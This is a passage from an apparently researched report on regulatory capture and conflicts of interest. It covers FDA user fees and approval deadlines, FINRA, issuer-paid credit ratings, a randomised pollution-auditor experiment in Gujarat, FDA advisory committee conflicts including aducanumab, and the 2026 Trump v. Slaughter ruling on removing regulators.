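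The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced fees for new medicines. From October 2026 a company pays $4.6 million to apply for approval of a drug if the application needs clinical data, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays about $417,000 a year for each approved product. The application fee is due when the company applies, whatever the FDA later decides, but a company that reapplies after a refusal does not pay again. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask the FDA for a waiver for its first drug.

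The FDA gains very little money by approving any one drug. A formula in the law determines the total fee revenue, and the FDA sets its rates to match. Annual product fees bring in 80% of that revenue, according to a notice in the Federal Register, but an extra product mainly divides the same total among more products. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding of the agency above a set level, as the American Action Forum, a think tank, explains.

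The industry has more influence over the terms of the programme. The law behind the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the companies over what the money will pay for. The FDA's published minutes show the two sides discussing matters as small as how the agency accounts for its time-reporting licences. Consumer groups attend separate meetings. At one in April 2026, officials gave them an overview of the proposed agreement, and the groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to an FDA summary (2026).

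The FDA published its draft for 2028 to 2032 in August. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that it keeps the existing targets for reviewing new drugs and halves the application fee for some drugs that companies first test in the United States. Two large industry associations supported the draft, one of which described itself as a lead negotiator. Congress can reject it, but the FDA would lose much of its drug-review budget if the fees lapsed, and patients and consumers have no comparable sum to bargain with.

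### What the companies paid for

In return for the fees, the FDA promised to review drugs faster, finishing 90% of reviews within 12 months for ordinary drugs and six months for priority drugs, those that could significantly improve on existing treatments. In 1997 the target for ordinary drugs became ten months. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted, but missing them would put the next renewal of the fees at risk. The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or refusing a drug.

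The average time to approve a drug fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Approval times were already falling before the fees began, and Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, estimated that they would have reached 20.4 months if the earlier trend had continued. They attribute the further reduction of about six months to the user fee programme, mostly in its first five years. The programme brought both deadlines and money for more reviewers, and this estimate cannot separate their effects.

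The deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the deadlines, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines, and when the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, their peak moved too.

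It is harder to say whether this haste let dangerous drugs through. Daniel Carpenter, who helped to write the strict definition of capture, published a study with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% of the others.

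The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these figures. One of its officials said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In July Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. These rates amount to roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would change the comparison considerably.

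The 2012 study covered more years and accounted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Among 337 drugs, those approved just before a deadline had about three times the odds of a later black box warning and seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study's data contained clear errors and its analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so both sides of the dispute had an interest in the outcome.

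There is also an innocent explanation for a link. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, and the drugs they are still arguing about in the last two months may be riskier to begin with.

Regulators hurry even when nobody has paid them to, so an agency funded entirely by taxes could also rush its decisions. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. The industry helped to obtain the FDA's deadlines, but so did patients' groups that wanted new treatments sooner, and those groups may have been right. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access saved 180,000 to 310,000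 years of life and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000, though that upper estimate looks far too low if the painkiller Vioxx killed as many people as some epidemiologists believe.

### FINRA, a regulator that brokers pay for

In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to police their own members under the SEC. FINRA took over this work in 2007, when the brokers' existing association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets the examinations that brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. It also runs the arbitration system that settles most disputes between brokers and their customers.

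FINRA receives no tax money. Its member firms pay fees based on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume, plus fees to register staff. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects. Because this could tempt it to punish firms for the money, its policy is to ignore fines when it sets staff pay. A firm that resents an inspection cannot easily withhold its fees, because almost any firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to FINRA.

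The industry has a say in how FINRA is run. Member firms elect seven of its governors, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which can reject or change them. The SEC also hears appeals from members whom FINRA has punished, and can inspect FINRA and remove its officers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

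The SEC has sometimes supervised FINRA only lightly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that the SEC had done little or nothing to review FINRA's governance or its executives' pay.

Researchers cannot easily measure how well FINRA works, because nearly all brokers belong to it and there is no comparable group outside it. But they can study the disciplinary records it publishes. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Some of these records are customer settlements, which do not always prove wrongdoing, but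 the high rate of repeat offences suggests that FINRA lets too many bad brokers stay.

FINRA probably could have identified many of them. Its own economists, Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, reported in 2015 that the 20% of brokers they predicted to be riskiest accounted for more than 55% of the money investors lost through misconduct.

The published records were also incomplete, because a broker can ask an arbitrator in FINRA's system to delete a customer's complaint. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021) studied 6,660 such requests in *Deleting Misconduct*. Brokers who had previously won a deletion were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so arbitrators were deleting information that would have warned investors. In 2023 FINRA made deletions harder to obtain.

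FINRA's worst known failure concerned Allen Stanford, who sold investors about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A committee of FINRA's own board found in 2009 that at least five sources had warned the organisation about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. But the brokers' funding of FINRA is hard to blame for this, because the SEC, a government agency, received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's much larger fraud and did not uncover it. FINRA, which some people now propose as a model for regulating AI, has a mixed record.

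### Credit ratings that borrowers pay for

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. American rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the companies issuing the bonds. Investors could share a rating with others who had not paid for it. An issuer needs a rating to sell its bonds, but it can also take its business to an agency that gives higher ratings.

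Moody's began charging issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, by John Xuefeng Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging them in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise came among bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where one would expect an agency to be tempted to rate generously.

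*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two other studies that support the same conclusion. One found that the ratings of a credit rating agency paid by issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The other compared how two teams within a single agency assessed complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored ratings after issue was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

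Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress. Fees cannot explain all of these downgrades, because the rating agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain new securities, so that the issuer could no longer choose. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC published its study in 2012 without setting up such a board.

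### An experiment with pollution auditors

A similar idea did get a proper test in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's air and water pollution. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

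Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants in the study reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. Most were textile factories. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, and the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

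- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges took their own readings, without warning, to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

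Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at plants under the old system. These showed that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely put a pollutant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one in that range, because it is legal but not suspiciously low.

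Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollutant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where the plant was not paying them, so the result can't be explained by better auditors choosing to join the new system. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

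The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. One common measure of organic pollution in waste water averaged 191 milligrams per litre in plants whose water received no further treatment, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been chance.

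The worst polluters made the largest cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits how the board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so an honest audit was a much greater risk to a very dirty plant than to one slightly over the limit. The size of the average fall in pollution is less certain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

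They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, using an incomplete estimate of what the plants spent on reducing pollution.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a higher flat fee and no risk of a check could keep the money and still invent the readings. Checks alone would do less if plants could keep hiring the most lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

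Other industries would need a different version. A financial auditor takes time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, but warn that the people checking the auditors might begin to collude with them over a longer period. The regulator must also be willing to act on accurate reports. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants, so plant owners had reason to take a bad report seriously.

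## Conflicts of interest on expert advisory committees

The experiment in Gujarat stopped factories from choosing and paying their own inspectors. In the United States, the FDA chooses the committee that reviews a company's drug, but the company may have been paying some of the members for years. Such payments create a conflict of interest, a financial or other tie that could bias an adviser's judgement. Conflicts are common because doctors often learn about a new heart drug by running a trial of it, and the manufacturer usually pays for the trial.

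### How a federal advisory committee works

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most outside committees that advise American federal agencies. There were about 1,000 of these committees at the start of 2025, including 33 at the FDA, according to *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* by Public Citizen, a consumer group that often testifies at committee meetings. The Act requires each committee to have a fair balance of viewpoints, but it does not say how to measure balance, and courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the rule. The agency must announce meetings in advance, open them to the public, accept statements from outsiders and release the committee's papers. It may close a meeting only for specific reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. Britain's emergency science advisers, by contrast, met in private during the COVID-19 pandemic.

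Members of US federal advisory committees usually count as temporary government employees, so they may not take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse or child. Before each meeting they list their relevant investments, consulting work and grants. The Government Accountability Office reported in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that FDA staff rely on these declarations without checking them against other sources.

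If the staff find a financial conflict, the FDA can exclude the member or grant a waiver. One ground for a waiver is that the committee's need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. The FDA must publish the size of the interest and the reason for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, for example, it let a member advise on an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc, although the member owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing companies. The FDA said that it needed the member's expertise and that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property.

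Weaker ties, such as a close relationship with someone who has a stake in the decision, count only as an "appearance issue". The FDA can also let members with these ties take part, but it does not publish its decisions to do so. One non-voting member may represent industry and is exempt from the conflict rules.

Exclusions and waivers are both uncommon. GAO counted 2,566 invitations to members of 17 FDA drug committees from June 2018 to the end of fiscal year 2024, with 123 exclusions and 51 waivers. It is hard to judge whether the FDA made these decisions correctly, because in 2019 it withdrew its published ten-step procedure for making them. By March 2026 it had still not issued a replacement that a 2012 law required.

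### Do ties change votes?

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one adviser declared a conflict at 73% of them, most often consulting work or investments. On the anaesthetics committee, 51% of advisers' attendances involved a conflict, compared with 10% on the reproductive health committee.

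At 76 of the meetings, advisers voted yes or no on a particular drug. Comparing advisers within the same meeting, Lurie and colleagues found that those with any conflict were 10% more likely than the others to vote for the drug. Oddly, the effect came from advisers with ties to the company's competitors, who were 20% more likely to vote for it. Advisers with ties to the drug's own maker were 26% less likely to do so, but that comparison used only 11 meetings, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 61% less likely to 39% more likely. One explanation is that people who work for any drug company tend to view the whole industry more favourably.

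Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the conflicted advisers. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 of 43 meetings, but this proves little, because removing three people from a unanimous vote for a drug cuts its margin by three, whatever their reasons for supporting it. The outcome did not change at any meeting. That finding went against the case made by Public Citizen, which produced the study and wanted advisers with large conflicts off the committees.

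A 2005 meeting that the study did not cover had a different result. The committee considered three COX-2 inhibitors, the class of painkillers that includes Vioxx. Advisers who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other advisers. Without the conflicted advisers, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. But newspapers examined this meeting because it was controversial, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

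*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the company's favor, compared with members who had no ties. The odds were 1.16 times as high for members with ties to both the company and its competitors, a difference that could easily have been chance. They were 4.97 times as high for members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone.

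If a member with no ties has a 60% chance of voting for a drug, these odds imply a chance of about 69% for a member with ties to the company alone, 64% for a member with ties to several companies, and 88% for a member who sat only on that company's advisory boards.

Several ties might plausibly do less harm than one, because an expert who advises six companies can risk annoying one of them, and helping one may hurt another. An official with many possible employers is in a similar position. But the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could be due to chance. The advisory board estimate is also imprecise, and the true figure could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 15. In support of the idea, the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*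 (2016) also found that members who had received speaking or similar fees from both the company and its competitors were less likely than members with no ties to vote for the company.

None of these studies can show that the money caused the votes. Companies naturally invite doctors who already think well of their drugs onto their advisory boards, and these doctors might have voted for approval without being paid. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval. Members' level of expertise predicted their votes better than conflicts did.

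Each committee also usually includes a patient and a consumer representative, whose ties to industry tend to be less direct. Kanter (who published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter) and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked up the groups that these members belonged to. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11% of the meetings, the funders included the company whose drug was under review. The FDA's disclosure form covers such ties only in a small section headed "Other Involvements". The study did not test whether these members voted differently.

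### When the FDA overrules its advisers

A biased committee does less damage if the agency does not follow its advice. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's eventual action matched 88% of the votes they could compare. The advisers may have persuaded the FDA, but they may also have predicted what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may have arranged the meeting to get the answer it wanted.

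Studies disagree about whether the FDA is more or less willing than its advisory committees to approve products. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered 2008 to 2015 and found the FDA less likely than its advisers to approve new products. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA more often approved a drug its advisers had rejected than rejected one they had endorsed.

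Timing probably explains the difference, since the earlier study followed each drug for only a year after the vote. In Daval and colleagues' data, one year after the votes, the FDA had not approved 22 new drugs that its advisers supported and had approved eight that they opposed. By November 2022, excluding votes that a later meeting had replaced, five supported drugs remained unapproved and 20 opposed drugs had been approved. The FDA can be slow to approve a drug its advisers support, and a company can return with better evidence after a rejection. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence before approving the drug.

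Zhang told the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society that the FDA failed to act within a year after 12 of 27 advisory meetings on safety measures for drugs already on sale, which left it less strict than its advisers. In Daval and colleagues' data, which had a longer follow-up, the FDA's actions matched 23 of 26 committee votes on such measures. Zhang also found no link between advisers' conflicts of interest and disagreement with the FDA.

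### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known decision to overrule its advisers concerned aducanumab, an antibody that removes the amyloid protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After more data came in, Biogen reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

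The committee on nervous system drugs met in November 2020. The FDA and Biogen had jointly produced its briefing document, as the consumer group CSPI (2024) pointed out in a submission to the agency. An FDA statistician disagreed with the agency's clinical reviewers, who took a favourable view. When the advisers were finally asked whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The biostatistician Scott Emerson compared Biogen's analysis to firing a shotgun at a barn and then painting a target around the holes.

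In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through accelerated approval, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. At the November meeting an FDA official had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid in that way, so they never voted on this reasoning.

Three members of the committee resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later an author of the study by Daval and colleagues, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Another, the neurologist David Knopman, had missed the vote because he had worked on one of Biogen's trials, yet he opposed the approval.

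The FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate. Two House committees also investigated, and their staff reported in December 2022 that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". According to CSPI's summary, FDA staff worked closely with Biogen for months before the meeting, gave it draft text from the agency's own review and advised it on its presentation. The FDA said an internal review had found these contacts appropriate. In 2025 the inspector general reported on 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including aducanumab's.

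Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people took the drug. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling it and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Public Citizen attributes the withdrawal to concerns about safety and effectiveness, but Biogen said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments.

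The case is hard to classify as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Biogen tried to influence the FDA, but patients' groups also wanted the drug, some FDA officials sincerely believed in it, and one approval is not a pattern. The case does show a gap in the conflict rules. They applied to the advisers, who opposed approval, while the collaboration that worried investigators was between the company and the agency's own staff. The committee did not vote in favour of the drug even though its advisers had links with industry. In Kanter and Mankowitz's data, its consumer representative had ties to a company-funded group at 89% of its meetings, the highest rate of any committee.

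### Excluding experts or disclosing their ties

The simplest remedy is to exclude everybody with a conflict. Lurie and colleagues' recount suggests that this would rarely change the outcome, though the painkiller meeting shows that it sometimes could. But a review that the FDA commissioned found that conflict-free committees would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps impossible in some fields, according to The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*. Lurie and colleagues thought this difficulty was exaggerated, since seven of the 16 committees they studied already had conflicts at no more than 20% of attendances.

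Committee members seem to favour allowing experts with conflicts of interest to serve, according to Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. The finding comes from a survey by 3D Communications, a consulting firm that prepares drug companies for these meetings, so it deserves some suspicion.

A narrower rule could exclude people whose only ties are to the company under review, especially members of its advisory boards, and keep those who work with several firms. This fits Pham-Kanter's results and would exclude fewer experts, but the difference between one tie and several is still uncertain.

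In 2007 Congress limited the share of advisory committee places that the FDA could fill by granting conflict-of-interest waivers. The limit tightened each year until Congress removed it in 2012. GAO cites two studies that found fewer waivers after the law took effect. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2024, with no limit in force, waivers still covered no more than about 4% of participants a year. However, counting waivers doesn't measure whether the advice improved, and a limit on them does not cover appearance issues.

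Disclosure is a simpler remedy. From January 2002 the FDA asked committee members at meetings on specific products to disclose the type and value of each conflict, and whether it involved the company under review or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance soon reached at least 94%, but the rates of conflict and exclusion barely changed. Members of the public who speak at the meetings need not declare a conflict, but 43% of 1,481 testimonies over nine years came from speakers who disclosed one, according to PharmaVoice.

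Disclosure may even make advice worse. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of jars of coins with the help of advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. These advisers inflated their advice more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough. An FDA committee differs in important ways, since its members argue with one another in public and the agency's scientists have seen the data. The experiment is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but it doesn't show that FDA advisers behave this way.

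Another remedy is to appoint more methodologists, such as biostatisticians, who are trained to judge whether a trial can support its conclusions. They can come from outside the field, which makes them less likely to have worked with the company or its rivals. Emerson's part in the aducanumab meeting is encouraging, but it is one example, and the studies of FDA votes do not compare committees with more and fewer methodologists. The change would at least be easy to make, because the FDA already chooses temporary members for each meeting. They made up half of the 1,315 participants covered by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

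That study also addresses the concern that the FDA picks temporary members who will agree with it. The FDA's later action matched the majority view of temporary members at 87.5% of meetings and that of permanent members at 80.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

After the aducanumab case, CSPI proposed that the FDA and the company prepare their presentations separately. This would not remove any adviser's conflict of interest, but it would give the committee an independent account of the evidence to compare with the company's.

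### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA was using its advisory committees less even before 2025. It consulted them on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and 6% in 2021, according to a study that Public Citizen cites. Under Marty Makary, who became commissioner in 2025, the number of meetings fell further, from 38 in 2024 to 14 in 2025, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. The agency also closed four committees.

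Officials defended the change partly on grounds of bias. In April 2025 Makary said that the FDA would limit the role of drug company employees on its committees. These members' loyalties were already known, and in most cases they could not vote. A senior official later told reporters that committees were slow and costly and that some members had conflicts of their own. Meetings are expensive for companies too. Sydnexis, which makes a treatment for short-sightedness, said it had spent millions preparing for one that the FDA then cancelled. The agency refused to approve the drug two months later.

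The FDA also followed its advisers less often in 2025, although it held too few meetings to establish a trend. The investment bank Jefferies counted only seven and found that the FDA went against three of the votes, or 43%, compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Two of the three decisions were approvals after a negative vote. The third was the refusal of SI-6603, the slipped disc injection on which the member with the competing shares had advised.

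The FDA has begun to hold "expert panels", which it says fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Public Citizen counted six by February 2026. At the panel on hormone treatment for the menopause, members of the public could not testify and the FDA published no statements about panellists' conflicts of interest. The agency later removed most of the boxed warnings on oestrogen products. The change may have been medically sound, but the public had less opportunity to judge the panel's balance than at an advisory committee meeting.

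Makary left in May 2026, and the committees on Tudriqev and Capricor's therapy met in July. That month, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, FDA staff also raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before a panel met on peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics sell as treatments. The panel narrowly backed broader use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had earlier replaced every member of the national vaccine advisory committee, favoured the change.

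On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new committee members. Three agency officials had told Lawrence in March that the White House had to approve new members, a decision career staff used to make.

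## Political control of expert bodies

When the White House approves the FDA's new advisers, it may only be supervising an agency that voters expect it to run, or it may be moving towards politicisation, in which elected leaders override or replace experts to get the findings they prefer.

Any government that relies on experts has to decide how far to protect them from politicians. A president who can dismiss regulators at will can dismiss them for inconvenient findings, but regulators whom nobody can dismiss have less reason to care what voters want and may still listen to the industry. Members of the Civil Aeronautics Board had fixed terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the Board still shielded the major airlines from competition until politicians appointed reformers to it. The evidence on central banks favors protecting experts, since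 inflation tends to be higher under governors whom politicians have installed for their own purposes.

### Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the twentieth century, Congress protected regulators by putting a commission in charge and limiting the president's power to dismiss its members. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was an early example. It has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

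President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, in 1933 because they disagreed about policy. Humphrey died soon afterwards and his executor sued for the lost salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on dismissals. It reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the commissioners did not exercise the executive power that the Constitution gives the president. Congress later set up many other agencies on the same understanding.

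In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners without accusing either of neglect or misconduct. The letter to one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, called her service "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Slaughter sued, and the lower courts ruled for her because they had to follow the 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled that decision.

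Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned from the clause of the Constitution that vests executive power in a single president. He argued that officials use that power on the president's behalf, so the president must be free to remove them. Otherwise voters could not hold anybody responsible for what those officials did. Removal, Roberts wrote in a passage quoted by Texas Standard, lets officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people". The FTC writes binding rules, brings lawsuits for the government and judges cases itself, all of which the majority counted as executive work.

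Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. She pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal, that early judges and politicians disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that she also expected "chaos" as lower courts tried to work out which other officials had lost their protection from removal.

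Voters also elect Congress, which chose to protect the commissioners, and this weakens the majority's argument about accountability. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, acknowledged that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that a president would control them, and that it would now struggle to take the power back because a president would probably veto the attempt.

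On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, saying she might have made false statements in mortgage agreements. In *Trump v. Cook* the Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because Trump had not given her a proper chance to answer the accusation. It also upheld the law that protects the governors. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which operated independently of early presidents, and on the principle that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference" (Paul, Weiss, 2026).

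Critics on both sides thought this inconsistent. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, and Clarence Thomas would have applied it to the Federal Reserve too. Roberts's answer is mainly historical, but the economic argument for independence applies beyond central banks, because a government is also tempted to break its promises to a company that has built a water network.

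*Slaughter* directly settles only the FTC's position, but the Congressional Research Service thinks that members of dozens of similar commissions, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, now have little protection from removal. The decision matters less for agencies whose heads never had that protection, such as the FDA and the federal centre that tests AI models. Congress can still require a minimum number of commissioners, or votes from both parties, before a commission acts. Such rules would slow a president down, but they could also stop the agency from working at all.

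### A committee whose advice has legal force

Unlike the officials in *Slaughter*, members of an expert advisory body are not supposed to have legal power of their own, and department heads have usually found them easier to replace. But the law sometimes gives their advice so much weight that they come close to having such power.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, since 1964. Its working groups review the evidence on a vaccine, the committee votes in public, and the CDC director decides whether to adopt its recommendation. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the committee, describes the effects of a recommendation. Private insurers must cover a recommended vaccine at no cost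 to the patient. The recommendations also affect benefits for veterans and people on low incomes, and whether doctors are protected from lawsuits over a vaccine's side effects.

A vote by ACIP can therefore be worth a great deal to a manufacturer, so there is good reason to worry about its members' ties to industry. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines who became health secretary in February 2025, said the committee was "plagued" with conflicts of interest and that 97% of its members had them.

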